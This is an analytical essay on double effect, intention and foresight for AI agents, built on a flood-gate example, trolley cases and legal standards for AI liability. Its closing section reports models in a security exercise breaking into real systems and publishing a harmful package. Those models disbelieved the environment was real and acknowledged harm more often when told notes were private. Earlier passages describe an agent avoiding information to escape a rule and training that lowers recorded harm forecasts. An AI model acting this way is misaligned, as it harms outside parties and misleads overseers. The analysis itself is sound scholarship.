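The two tests disagree about the curved channel. Even if the farmhouse were certain to flood, the river would still flow straight into the village unless the agent diverted it, so the agent would still have a reason to divert it. If the village were certain to stay dry, that alone would remove the reason. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that the agent does not intend to flood the farmhouse, although its plan depends on the flood.

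The deletion test fails when a plan contains more harm than it needs. Suppose an agent pushes two large men off the footbridge, and either man's body would stop the trolley. Deleting either man's fall leaves the other to stop the trolley, so neither death counts as a means. If the model does not class pushing as bad in itself, the rule forbids pushing one man but permits pushing two. The guarantee test gives the right answer here, because if either man were already on the track, the agent would have no reason to push anyone. A cautious designer could run both tests and reject a plan that fails either.

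Deletion can also take a long time. One set of deletions that defeats the plan is enough to show that a harm is a means, but showing that it is not a means may require trying every set, and a harm that occurs in 30 actions has about a billion sets. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan for double effect is "co-NP-complete", which means that no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether each action is acceptable in itself takes little time. Checking whether a plan leads to the best reachable outcome is believed to be harder than checking double effect, since it requires searching all possible plans.

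*On the computational complexity of ethics* (Stenseke, 2024) finds similar obstacles for most moral theories and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. These results concern the worst case, but the flood-gate agent's plan has only one harmful effect in one action, so checking it takes a single deletion.

### Proportion and the least harmful option

The traditional doctrine demands a proportionately serious reason for causing harm. The formal versions instead add up the good and the harm, so killing 100 people to save 101 can pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Catholic writers also consider how certain the harm is and how closely it depends on the act. A rule without probabilities cannot distinguish a 0.9 chance of flooding the farmhouse from a certainty. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues argue that machines should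 take account of uncertainty over whole sequences of actions, and that different moral theories may judge the outcomes differently.

One traditional formulation, from the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*, adds that an agent who can achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. Under this clause, the flood-gate agent may not divert the water, because closing the gates by hand would keep both the village and the farmhouse dry. Taken literally, the clause would require closing the gates by hand even if the labour cost 1,200 instead of 12.

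Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel formalise an even stricter rule, based on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics. A plan fails if it ends with any harm that some other plan would have avoided. No plan passes in either of their trolley cases, because every plan ends with a death that another plan would have avoided. In the flood-gate case, doing nothing and diverting both fail. If labour counts as a harm, closing the gates fails too, because diverting would avoid the labour. If labour does not count, closing the gates is the only permissible plan, however much labour it takes.

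Michael Walzer's version, which requires agents to accept some extra risk or loss to reduce harm, avoids both extremes, but a designer must choose how much loss to require. Suppose the designer weights harm to others k times as heavily as losses to the agent. Diverting causes an expected loss of 9 to the farmhouse, and closing the gates causes a loss of 12 to the agent, so the agent must close them if k is at least 12/9, or about 1.33. If k were 1, the requirement would add nothing, since the agent already weighs the farmhouse equally with its own labour. The doctrine does not determine k, much as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blame does not determine N.

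### Whether intention bears on permissibility

The philosopher Warren Quinn defended the doctrine by comparing the complaints of two groups of victims. An agent can harm people by deliberately involving them in something that serves its purpose, or it can harm them without wanting anything from them. Quinn thought that victims in the first group have a stronger complaint, because the agent uses them in a plan they have not agreed to join. He thought that harming them could still be justified, but only by a larger benefit than the other kind of harm requires.

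Shelly Kagan tested this idea with a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others. If someone else shoved the soldier onto it, we would say that person intended the harm as a means, and Kagan argues that we should say the same when the soldier jumps. Yet the soldier seems to act permissibly, so harm as a means is sometimes acceptable. Quinn's defenders can reply that the soldier consents. Patients who agree to an amputation also consent, and they benefit from it. The formal versions account for neither consent nor benefit to the person harmed, and would forbid the amputation if its model made the loss of the limb a means to survival. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel acknowledge that HERA's models do not represent the people affected, so they cannot show whether someone who is harmed is also compensated.

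Other critics deny that the agent's intentions matter to permissibility at all, a view that Markoč calls the "irrelevance thesis". Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a military target near civilians. She found it absurd to answer that this depends on what he would intend. He needs to know about the target, the danger to civilians and the other options, and he can't learn any of this by examining his own mind. Scanlon likewise holds that permissibility depends on the reasons for and against an act, whether or not the agent acts for those reasons. A bad intention may show that the agent deserves blame and help predict what the agent will do next.

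The two driving systems illustrate this objection. The formal doctrine forbids the system that likes killing dogs from hitting the dog, but its only other option is to hit the person, which is clearly worse. A defender could reply that the system should hit the dog for a different reason, but it may not be able to change its reasons just before a crash. The designer had more time and had good reason to reject the system beforehand, because it will hit dogs even when nobody is in danger. Scanlon can accept this reason, since the system's intention serves only to predict its behaviour.

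Kamm keeps a constraint on harmful means but does not make it depend on the agent's motives. She holds that, in the plain trolley case, someone who turns the trolley only to kill an enemy on the side track acts permissibly, because the death is not what saves the five. The plan-based rule would forbid this act because the death is the agent's goal. A program could follow Kamm by ignoring the agent's actual goal and running the deletion test on the good outcome that might justify the act.

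Some defenders of double effect similarly say that an act is permissible if someone *could* perform it with good intentions. Frugé (2018) objects that someone could usually perform the same act with bad intentions, and sees no reason why the possibility of good intentions should decide whether the act is permissible. One could answer that this possibility shows that the act has an adequate justification. But then the justification makes the act permissible, as Scanlon holds, and the intention is not needed to explain why.

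## Whether the line between means and side effect depends on the choice of variables

The doctrine of double effect can guide a choice only if there is a definite answer to whether a harm is a means or a side effect. In the loop version of the trolley problem, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention can give either answer, depending on how many variables the modeller uses to represent what happens to the person on the side track.

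### The loop case in two models

Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of utility for every death, so pulling the lever is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −5. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first use three outcome variables: TH (the trolley hits the person), D (the person dies) and TS (the trolley stops before it reaches the five). TH is 1 exactly when the agent pulls the lever, and the other equations are D = TH and TS = TH.

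Holding one outcome as it would be after pulling gives these values for doing nothing:

- If the trolley hits the person anyway, he dies and the trolley stops, so doing nothing is worth −1.
- If the trolley stops anyway, nobody dies, so doing nothing is worth 0.
- If the person dies anyway, the trolley still kills the five, so doing nothing is worth −6.

Doing nothing is at least as good as pulling if either the collision or the stop is certain, but not if only the death is certain. The agent therefore intends to hit the person and to stop the trolley, but does not intend to kill him.

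A smaller model drops TH and sets TS = D. If D is fixed at 1, the trolley stops even if the agent does nothing, so doing nothing is worth −1, the same as pulling. In this model, the agent therefore intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that intention is "very much model dependent". They think the smaller model is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the person without killing him.

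The equation TS = D makes sense only if D means that the trolley runs into the person and kills him, since a fatal heart attack on the side track would not stop the trolley. D therefore combines two facts, the collision and the death, and only the collision stops the trolley.

Extra variables do not always change what the agent intends. If the model also had a variable for whether the body jams the wheels, the agent would intend the jam too, because it lies on the path from the lever to the rescue. The agent no longer intends the death only because the larger model puts the death on a side branch, where nothing the agent wants depends on it.

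### A flood that saves the village

A changed version of the flood-gate case has the same structure. The farm now lies in a natural basin upstream of the village, and diverted water is certain to fill it. A full basin holds back enough of the river to keep the village dry, however the water got there. On the curved channel, a flooded farmhouse could not keep the village dry by itself. Diverting is now worth −10, and doing nothing is still worth −50.

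One modeller uses a single variable for the flooding of the farm, while another uses two, one for whether the basin fills and one for whether the house is ruined. The table compares diverting with doing nothing.

| Model | Outcome fixed as diverting would leave it | Utility of doing nothing | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable | The farm floods | −10 | Yes |
| Two variables | The basin fills | −10 | Yes |
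| Two variables | The house is ruined | −60 | No |

The choice of model also changes the result of the deletion test in the plan-based version of double effect. Deleting the flooding of the farm leaves the village under water, so the rule forbids diverting the river, but deleting only the ruin of the house leaves the village dry, so the rule permits it. The river and the agent's beliefs and preferences are the same in both models.

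### The closeness problem

Philosophers knew of this difficulty long before anyone formalised it. *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) discusses an operation in which a surgeon crushes an unborn child's skull to save a woman who would otherwise die in labour. Supporters of the doctrine condemned this as directly intending the child's death. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that, strictly, only the crushing is a means to saving the woman, not the death.

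Foot thought Hart's reading would make nonsense of the doctrine. She imagined a party of cavers trapped by rising water behind a fat man stuck in the cave's mouth. They have a stick of dynamite. On Hart's reading, they could say that they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces" and that his death was a side effect. Foot replied that blowing him up and killing him are "much too close" to separate, but conceded that supporters of the doctrine would find it hard to say where to draw the line.

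Jonathan Bennett made the difficulty worse in his 1980 lectures, published in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*. His test for intention resembles an intervention. We suppose the agent believed that the outcome would not happen, change his other beliefs only where they concern what the outcome would cause, and ask whether he would still have acted. By this test, a terror bomber does not intend to kill civilians, even though he seems to need their deaths to lower enemy morale. Bennett points out that the plan needs the victims' bodies to be "inoperative" only for long enough to convince people that they are dead. The bomber would lose nothing if they all revived after the war.

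A rule that anyone who intends a change also intends it to be permanent seems to fail in another of Bennett's examples. A politician breaks up a trade union to prevent a strike in December. He knows that the union will never recover, but he would have done the same if it were going to recover in January. He seems to intend a month of disunity and only foresee the end of the union. Bennett found the result about the bomber absurd but could not rule it out without also ruling out the sensible result about the politician. He inferred that the idea of intending something as a means has no firm theoretical basis.

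In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) tries to answer the general objection that if intentions are this fine-grained, an agent hardly ever needs to intend harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged.

### Events that are too close to separate

The terror bomber's excuse, that he needs people only to look dead, may depend on a misplaced arrow in the causal diagram. Fitzpatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, argues that the bomber has no bombs that merely stun, so he plans to make people look dead by killing them. Their deaths then lie on the path from the bombs to the fall in morale, and he intends them. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives the same answer, with the caveat that it will not work for subtler cases.

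Fitzpatrick agrees that the bomber can reply that the blast puts people into a condition that looks like death, and that this condition also happens to kill them. On that description, death is a side effect again.

Fitzpatrick's main proposal is that two outcomes are too close to separate if one constitutes the other, rather than merely causing it, and the agent knows this. For example, a man's being blown to bits constitutes his being killed. Turning a trolley, by contrast, causes a death further down the track, and that death is a separate event even if it is equally certain.

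This suggests that, in a causal model, an intervention on a variable makes sense only if that variable could change while its causes stayed the same. We cannot sensibly suppose that the dynamite blows the man to bits but leaves him alive, so a modeller should use a single variable for his being blown to bits and his death, which means that the cavers intend his death.

The loop case is harder. If the trolley crushes the person, Fitzpatrick's account implies that the agent intends the death. But the collision might only wound him, leaving him certain to bleed to death the next day. Fitzpatrick considers a woman who cuts an attacker to distract him, knowing that he will later die for lack of medical help. He concludes that she intends the cut but not the death, because they are separate events. By the same reasoning, the agent in the loop case would intend only the wound. Under the doctrine,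 the wound would still count against the plan, but it is hard to see why a slower death should make the plan easier to justify.

Fitzpatrick accepts that his account has grey areas, and the farm case seems to fall into one. He argues that destroying an area constitutes destroying the people in it, so a pilot who flattens a district to kill one militant also intends the other deaths. Similarly, filling the basin constitutes putting the house under water. But if the walls collapse a week later, that is a separate event, and it may cause most of the loss.

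An account of closeness can also condemn too much. Jeff McMahan's *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) points out that if killing civilians is too close to making them seem dead for their deaths to count as a side effect, the same may be true of killing an attacker and incapacitating him. But some supporters of the doctrine want to treat the attacker's death as a side effect of self-defence.

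Fitzpatrick makes an exception for relations that exist only by convention. Suppose a university rule makes any student with a failing grade ineligible for financial aid. A teacher who knows the rule can give the grade without intending the loss of aid, because someone else made the rule. This exception could excuse much of the harm that software does. For example, a billing program could mark an account as unpaid without intending the customer to lose power, even if it predicts that the electricity company will cut off the customer under its rules.

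### Harmful involvement

Quinn tried to avoid the problem of closeness by proposing that harm is harder to justify when it results from deliberately involving the victims in something that serves the agent's purpose. The agent need not intend the harm itself. In the loop case, the agent needs the trolley to hit the person, and the collision kills him. This counts as harmful involvement whether or not the model has a separate variable for his death. In the plain trolley case, the agent needs nothing from the person on the side track.

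Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, argue that the problem returns. In their example, Jack wants Sam out of the library so that he can ask Mary for a date. He lures Sam away by making up a story about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam for his own purpose and wronged him slightly by lying, and Sam died as a result. Quinn's wording therefore puts Jack in the same category as the terror bomber.

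One could require the harm to come from exactly the part of the involvement that served the agent's purpose. This would clear Jack, who needed Sam out of the library but did not need him on that road. But as Fischer and colleagues note, it would arguably also clear the bomber, who needed people only to seem dead.

A simpler repair is to require that the agent foresaw the harm, which is how Fitzpatrick interprets Quinn. This distinguishes the bomber, who foresaw the deaths, from Jack, who did not foresee the accident. Fitzpatrick gives a different counterexample, in which a pilot plans to bomb a city whose inhabitants have left without the enemy government knowing. The government will see the destruction from afar and believe that huge numbers have died. At the last minute the pilot learns that the inhabitants have returned, but bombs the city anyway. This seems no better than terror bombing,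 yet the plan does not require anyone to be in the city, so Quinn's principle treats the deaths like those in the plain trolley case.

The farmhouse case is similar, because the basin would save the village equally well if the farmhouse were empty. But the agent needs the farmer's land, and Quinn's principle does not make clear whether using people's land counts as involving them. The principle gives more consistent results for harm to people's bodies than for damage to their property.

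### The agent's own concepts

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's remark about what the agent can imagine suggests that the agent's own concepts should determine the variables. The philosopher Gilbert Harman put a similar suggestion to Bennett. Harman argued that if someone has never distinguished two results in thought, we should not say that he intends one without the other. Bennett replied that briefly imagining one result without the other is enough to distinguish them. An arsonist might imagine the fire running backwards like a film once the insurance company has paid, and he could then say that he intended the building to be in ashes only until the money arrived.

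If Harman is right, whether someone intends to kill can depend on what he has imagined. Two bombers could expect the same deaths and want the same results, but only the one who had never imagined his victims reviving would intend to kill them.

The suggestion has an even odder consequence for artificial agents, because designers often choose the agents' variables. A flood controller with one sensor for the whole farm would intend to flood the farm. If an engineer added a second sensor so that the controller tracked the basin and the house separately, it would intend only to fill the basin, and would seem more innocent even though it did the same thing.

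The distinction between the basin and the house matters if it affects the agent's behaviour. For example, the agent might pay for a wall that kept the house dry while the basin filled. *Closeness, conscience, and best interests* (Black, 2019) quotes Ralph Wedgwood applying a similar test to the footbridge case. If the man survived the collision, the pusher's plan would not require killing him. Wedgwood concluded that the pusher could legitimately claim to intend only the collision.

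Fitzpatrick objects that such tests show only that the death was not an end in itself, and that it may still have been the means the agent chose. This objection works if the plan depends on the death, but in the footbridge case the plan depends only on the collision. To show that the agent also intends the death, Fitzpatrick has to rely on closeness.

### Including every morally significant variable

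One could instead require the modeller to include every variable that matters morally. That would stop a modeller from hiding the harm to the farmer by leaving the house out altogether.

But the requirement makes the closeness problem worse. In the loop, the collision and the death both matter morally, and in a model that includes both, the agent does not intend the death. This larger model is also more accurate than the smaller one, because only it can represent that the trolley would still stop if the person survived the collision. For the same reason, a complete and accurate model of the farm has separate variables for the basin and the house, and in that model the agent does not intend the ruin.

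The opposite policy, merging all outcomes that are certain to occur together, is no better. In the plain trolley case, it would merge turning the trolley with the death on the side track, so the agent would intend the death too. Khaitovich and Özgün give another reason to keep fine distinctions. A dental patient is certain to lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. If he accepts the treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of keeping his teeth but not a 50% chance of losing them, even though these describe the same odds.

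### Who decides on the description

The doctrine's supporters need another reason to prefer one description, since accuracy alone does not give the verdicts they want. Elizabeth Anscombe, whom Gould quotes, denied that agents can exclude other descriptions of what they are doing simply by choosing one. R. A. Duff thought it logically absurd to say that someone could intend to decapitate a person without intending the person's death. Alison Hills disagrees, holding that it is possible to intend one thing and not another however close they are, even if they are identical.

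*What have I done?* (Chappell 2013) appeals to people's ordinary, shared understanding of what counts as performing an action. Most people would say that the cavers who blow up the fat man are killing him, whatever the cavers tell themselves. A jury can apply this standard as it stands, but someone would have to spell it out for a program. Ordinary usage also gives little guidance on whether flooding a basin and ruining the house in it are one action or two.

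The right level of detail may depend on the purpose of the model. To predict whether the agent would send more water if the house survived, the model needs separate variables for the basin and the house. But for judging how the agent treats the person in the loop, the fact that its plan requires doing something to him that it knows will kill him seems to matter more than whether his death is useful. Quinn's principle, with foresight added, fits this judgment best, though it still gives the wrong answer about the evacuated city.

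A designer could apply Quinn's principle by recording whose body or property each variable concerns. The program would reject a plan if the agent intended to affect a person and expected this to cause that person serious harm. It would need an exception for surgery and other harms that people consent to. A modeller could still cheat by leaving a name off the record, but a reviewer could easily see that "the trolley hits the man" concerns the man. Deciding whether his being hit and his dying are one event is much harder.

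Choosing convenient variables makes no difference under a rule that treats near-certain side effects the same as intended harm. In the two-variable model of the farm, diverting the water is certain to ruin the house, so the agent obliquely intends the ruin by Ashton's formula at any threshold below 1. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for the loss of the house, relative to doing nothing, is 1 in both models. The choice of variables causes problems under rules such as double effect, which treat means and side effects differently.

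## Whether the agent's own foresight or a reasonable standard should count

In the flood-gate case so far, the agent's forecast of 0.9 for the farmhouse has been correct. But real agents misjudge risks, and the verdict then depends on whose probabilities we use. A harm is *foreseen* if the agent predicted it, and *foreseeable* if the agent could or should have predicted it.

### The drunk driver and the careless doctor

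Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula for blameworthiness works with any probability distribution, and they leave the user to choose the most appropriate one because of cases where the agent's own estimate is poor. A drunk driver who runs over a pedestrian may honestly have thought an accident unlikely, but that should not reduce his blame. In another case, a doctor who believes that a drug is harmless gives it to a patient with a heart condition, who dies. The doctor was too lazy to read the literature that came with the drug, which warned about such patients. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probability that the doctor would have assigned after reading the warning.

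The driver knew that he had been drinking but misjudged the danger, whereas the doctor lacked a fact that he ought to have found out. So "the probability the agent should have had" may mean a better inference from what the agent knew, or an inference from information it never had. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that foreseeability depends on what a prudent person would have foreseen from the present facts, usually those the defendant actually knew. This rule covers the driver, but it covers the doctor only if one adds a duty to inquire.

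### An agent that expects no flood

Suppose the flood-gate agent believes diverted water has a 0.05 chance of reaching the farmhouse, while any competent forecaster with the same river readings would have estimated 0.9. The table shows the agent's blame for the flooded farmhouse with N = 20, both when closing the gates by hand costs 12 and when it costs 5.

| | Agent's forecast (0.05) | Competent forecast (0.9) |
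|---|---|---|
| Blame relative to doing nothing | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Blame relative to closing by hand, labour 12 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Blame relative to closing by hand, labour 5 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Best action, labour 12 | Divert | Divert |
| Best action, labour 5 | Divert | Close by hand |

The agent's overall blame is 0.05 by its own forecast and 0.9 by the competent one, whatever the labour costs. But the mistake matters much more when the labour is cheap. At a cost of 12, the agent would have diverted the water even with the competent forecast. At a cost of 5, the competent forecast would have led it to close the gates, so the house floods because of the mistake. The formula does not reflect this difference because it does not include whether a better forecast would have changed the agent's choice.

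One can use a better forecast than the agent's own to measure blame, but using it in the definition of intention gives absurd results. By the competent forecast, and with labour at 5, diverting the water is worth −9 and closing by hand is worth −5. If the reference set includes closing by hand, it contains an alternative better than the agent's choice even before one holds any outcome fixed. Every set of outcomes is then larger than necessary, so by that definition the agent intends nothing by diverting the water, not even to keep the village dry. This is plainly wrong, because the agent acted on the forecast it had, and only that forecast can explain why it acted.

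### How the legal levels divide

Criminal lawyers rank states of mind from intention down to negligence, and the levels differ in whether they depend on the agent's own foresight or a reasonable person's. The table applies these levels to the agent with the mistaken forecast and labour at 5.

| Level | Whose foresight counts | The flooded farmhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The agent's own | Not intended, since the agent did not aim at it |
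| Knowledge, or oblique intent | The agent's own, close to certainty | Not known, since the agent's forecast was 0.05 |
| Recklessness | The agent's own awareness of a risk, with an outside standard for whether the risk was reasonable | Probably not reckless |
| Negligence | A reasonable standard throughout | Negligent |

The agent was aware of some risk, so whether it was reckless depends on whether the risk was reasonable. The agent's own forecast put the expected loss from diverting the water at 0.5, and avoiding that loss would have cost 5. The competent forecast put the expected loss at 9, so a reasonable agent would have closed the gates. If labour costs 12, the agent would not even be negligent by this comparison.

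Recklessness has not always required awareness of a risk. In a case summarised in Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*, two boys aged 11 and 12 lit newspapers behind a shop and threw them under a wheelie bin. They expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, but the fire spread to the shop and caused £1 million of damage. Both sides agreed that neither boy had appreciated the risk. The trial judge applied an older objective test. The House of Lords overruled that test and held that a person is reckless only if he is aware of a risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take it.

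The *Model Penal Code* combines the two standards in a similar way. A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and this disregard must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Ashton points out that no single probability can mark an unreasonable risk, because a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is less serious than a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Preventing recklessness may be harder for a programmer than preventing intended harm, because the program must rank harms by severity and use an outside benchmark that may change.

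### The policeman on the car

English courts once applied an objective test of foresight even in murder cases. In March 1960 Jim Smith was driving a car loaded with stolen scaffolding clips when a police officer told him to pull in. Smith accelerated with the officer clinging to the car. After about 130 yards the officer fell under an oncoming vehicle and died. The prosecution argued that Smith had intended to cause the officer serious harm, but did not suggest that he had meant to kill him.

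The trial judge in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Smith* (1960) told the jury to convict Smith of capital murder if, as a reasonable man, he must have contemplated that serious harm was likely. The jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to death. The Court of Criminal Appeal reduced the conviction to manslaughter, holding that the jury should have considered whether Smith himself had realised, in about ten seconds, how likely a serious injury was. The House of Lords agreed with the trial judge. Lord Kilmuir said that once the jury had found an unlawful and voluntary act aimed at someone, "it matters not what the accused in fact contemplated". The test was what an ordinary, responsible man would have contemplated, provided the accused was sane and did not suffer from diminished responsibility.

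The ruling met severe criticism, and Parliament reversed its effect seven years later. Under section 8 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*, a jury does not have to infer that a person foresaw a result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of his actions. It must decide from all the evidence whether he did foresee it. In *Woollin*, Lord Steyn said that *Smith* had set the criminal law "on a wrong course". According to Ashton, the main problem was that the objective test brought intention too close to gross negligence, which made murder harder to distinguish from manslaughter.

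What a reasonable person would have foreseen still matters under the 1967 Act, but as evidence of what the defendant foresaw. The more obvious the danger, the less likely a jury is to believe a defendant who denies noticing it. An algorithm's forecast, however, may be open to inspection. If the flood-gate agent's log shows that it gave the flood a probability of 0.05, the obviousness of the danger can no longer prove that the agent foresaw the flood, only that it forecast badly.

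### Choosing not to know

A test based on the agent's own foresight gives the agent a reason to stay ignorant. Suppose the flood-gate agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the water reaching the farmhouse, and a free survey would show whether it will. The designer has forbidden the agent to divert the water if the agent puts that probability above 0.85. Labour again costs 12.

Without the survey, the agent is allowed to divert, which is worth −6. If it runs the survey, there is a 0.6 chance it learns that the house would certainly flood. The rule then requires it to close the gates, which is worth −12. There is a 0.4 chance it learns that diverting is harmless. Running the survey is therefore worth −7.2, so the agent refuses to run it. If the designer removed the rule, the agent would divert whatever the survey showed. Running the survey would then be worth −6, the same as not running it,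 and the agent would have no reason to refuse.

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts may treat a person who suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it. Ashton cites the American "ostrich instruction", which a judge uses to explain the doctrine to a jury. The doctrine does not cover everyone who fails to inquire. For example, a doctor who out of laziness never reads a drug's literature, and does not suspect any danger, is negligent rather than wilfully blind.

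Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention can help distinguish the agent from the doctor. If the agent were going to stay ignorant whatever it did, running the survey would be worth −6, the same as refusing it. The agent therefore refuses the survey in order to stay ignorant. The doctor skipped the reading to save effort, and would have skipped it even if he had been certain to learn its contents anyway. A designer could add a rule that any agent that intends to remain ignorant of a risk is judged by what it would have learned.

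The same doctrine can also apply to the people behind a system. Ashton argues that an accepted definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for owners to say they did not know what their algorithm was set to do. An owner who suspected what it was set to do but declined to test it would be in the same position as the agent that refused the survey.

### Forecasts that do not exist, or are wrong

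Some learning systems make no forecasts. In "model-free" reinforcement learning, a program learns only which actions have earned the most reward. Ashton notes that such programs have played games better than any human. If one of them ran the flood gates, it might divert the river because diversion had scored well in training, without any estimate of the probability that the farmhouse would flood. Engineers could run the program a thousand times and count the floods, but the resulting probability would be the engineers' forecast. A test that requires the agent's own foresight would therefore have no forecast to assess.

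Other systems do make forecasts, but these could be wrong in a way that excuses the system. Ashton thinks an algorithm could conceivably use a mistaken estimate of likelihood to avoid intending a crime. This could happen without anyone planning it. If developers penalise a system whenever it records a high forecast of harm and then acts anyway, training may lower the recorded forecasts instead of the harm.

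It may also be unfair to blame an agent for a mistaken forecast if it had no chance to make a better one. Holmes wrote that nobody can avoid a consequence that nobody can foresee. The driver could have stopped drinking and the doctor could have read the literature, but a flood controller with a fixed forecasting program had no earlier chance to do better. Its designers chose the program and the data, so the complaint that the controller *should* have foreseen the flood is most naturally about the people who built or deployed it.

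### What a reasonable algorithm would foresee

To apply a reasonable standard to a machine, a court needs something to compare the machine with. Ashton leaves open whether the "reasonable person" should become a "reasonable algorithm". The legal scholar Ryan Abbott has discussed this choice for driverless cars. If people and cars had to meet the same standard, it would rise as the cars improved, until ordinary human driving counted as negligent. This would at least save lives on the roads. Ashton doubts that it would bring any such benefit in financial trading, where it might only put people out of work.

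The answer also depends on how precisely one describes the harm. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) discusses a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Neither he nor the developer could have predicted that particular deal, but it is easy to predict that an agent free to negotiate might commit its user to a bad one. Yao accepts that general foreseeability can show that somebody owed a duty of care, but argues that it does not settle how to divide fault between the user and the developer.

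Yao therefore proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that does not depend on what the system foresaw. Its developer must build in four things:

- confirmation from the user before any high-risk action;
- a display of sources and uncertainty when the system gives advice;
- regular checks that the system is still pursuing what the user wanted;
- records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Under this standard, the flood-gate agent should have asked before sending water towards somebody's house, regardless of whether its forecast was 0.05 or 0.9. A court can check for such features more easily than it can examine a neural network. Yao thinks nobody yet understands neural networks well enough to use their internal workings as evidence. But the standard still depends on foresight, because somebody must decide in advance which actions are high-risk, and an agent that expects no flood may not recognise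 that its action is high-risk.

### The system's predictions as evidence

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would have courts look more closely at how an AI system works. They propose examining three observable characteristics as stand-ins for legal concepts. How the system pursues goals represents intent, how it makes predictions represents foresight, and its safeguards represent the standard of care. The system does not become a legal person. The findings go into a graph of who and what influenced the harm, which a court uses to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Mukherjee and Chang compare this to Roman law, which held masters liable for business their slaves conducted, although slaves had no legal standing.

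In their leading example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was lawful and general, so it does not show that the user knew about the copying. Evidence that the system had predicted infringement could help show that a developer or deployer with access to those predictions could have foreseen it too.

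An agent's recorded forecast is much stronger evidence that a harm was foreseeable than that it was unforeseeable. If the flood-gate agent had recorded a forecast of 0.9, its operator could hardly call the flood unforeseeable. A forecast of 0.05 would not show that the flood was unforeseeable, because a competent forecaster would have expected it. If courts gave low forecasts as much weight as high ones, a company could protect itself by installing a poor forecaster. Considering safeguards, as Mukherjee and Chang do, may let a court hold such a company responsible, but the court would then be relying on an outside standard rather than on the system's predictions.

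### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would rely on objective standards. They argue that current AI systems lack intentions in the way people have them, so rules that require intent could let those who use the systems escape liability. When a rule requires intent, they would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They would also require the people who design, maintain and use the program to take reasonable care, even where a human actor would be liable only for purpose, knowledge or recklessness.

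The presumption closely resembles the one that Parliament abandoned after *Smith*. Ayres and Balkin argue that it might suit machines better than people, because the best reason for examining a person's actual state of mind is to protect liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that a person accused of making threats online understood that the threats would frighten others. Otherwise, people might avoid lawful speech for fear of a mistaken conviction. This reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear.

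Suppose someone asks a language model to list a public figure's crimes and it invents some. To win a defamation suit under American law, a public figure must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to look for this state of mind in a language model. They compare the model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, and would consider whether its designers chose the training data carefully, tested the model and filtered its output. A user who wrote the prompt in order to defame the public figure would still be liable under the ordinary rules, because the user does have intentions.

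The argument from liberty is weakened by the fact that people bear the liability. A developer who fears being sued over a model's statements may withdraw a useful product, much as a speaker who fears a lawsuit may stay silent. Ayres and Balkin reply, in effect, that reasonable care is a flexible standard that leaves room for useful innovation. Their reply is persuasive for damages but less so for serious crimes, where requiring only a lack of reasonable care, instead of knowledge, would expose a merely careless engineer to a conviction meant for someone who acted knowingly.

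Gervais and Nay take a position between the two proposals. They would treat a system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes when enough of the listed factors are present, also without making the system a legal person. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) goes further than Ayres and Balkin and would make users of AI agents strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, even if they took reasonable care.

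### Models that took the internet for a simulation

The incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 show how far these standards can diverge. During security exercises, its models had to break into a fictional company's computers. They were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed.

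Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. It clearly treated the results of its actions as signs of the real internet only about 1% of the time. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79% to come from real systems. Anthropic also replayed part of the run and asked the model how likely its target was to be real. The model answered 5%, then lowered that to 1–2% when asked why it was going ahead.

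On those figures, the model did not *know* that it was attacking strangers. It may still have been reckless in the legal sense, because it acknowledged a risk, and a 5% chance of breaking into a stranger's computer is hard to justify for an exercise. Anthropic uses "reckless" more broadly, to cover a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, whether or not the model is aware of the risk.

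The 5% may not have been the model's real forecast. In other replays, 13% of the model's answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 27% when it was told that its answer was a private note. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity found weak evidence of unexpressed doubts, but no proof of deliberate dishonesty. A court trying to determine the model's own foresight would therefore have several inconsistent answers to consider.

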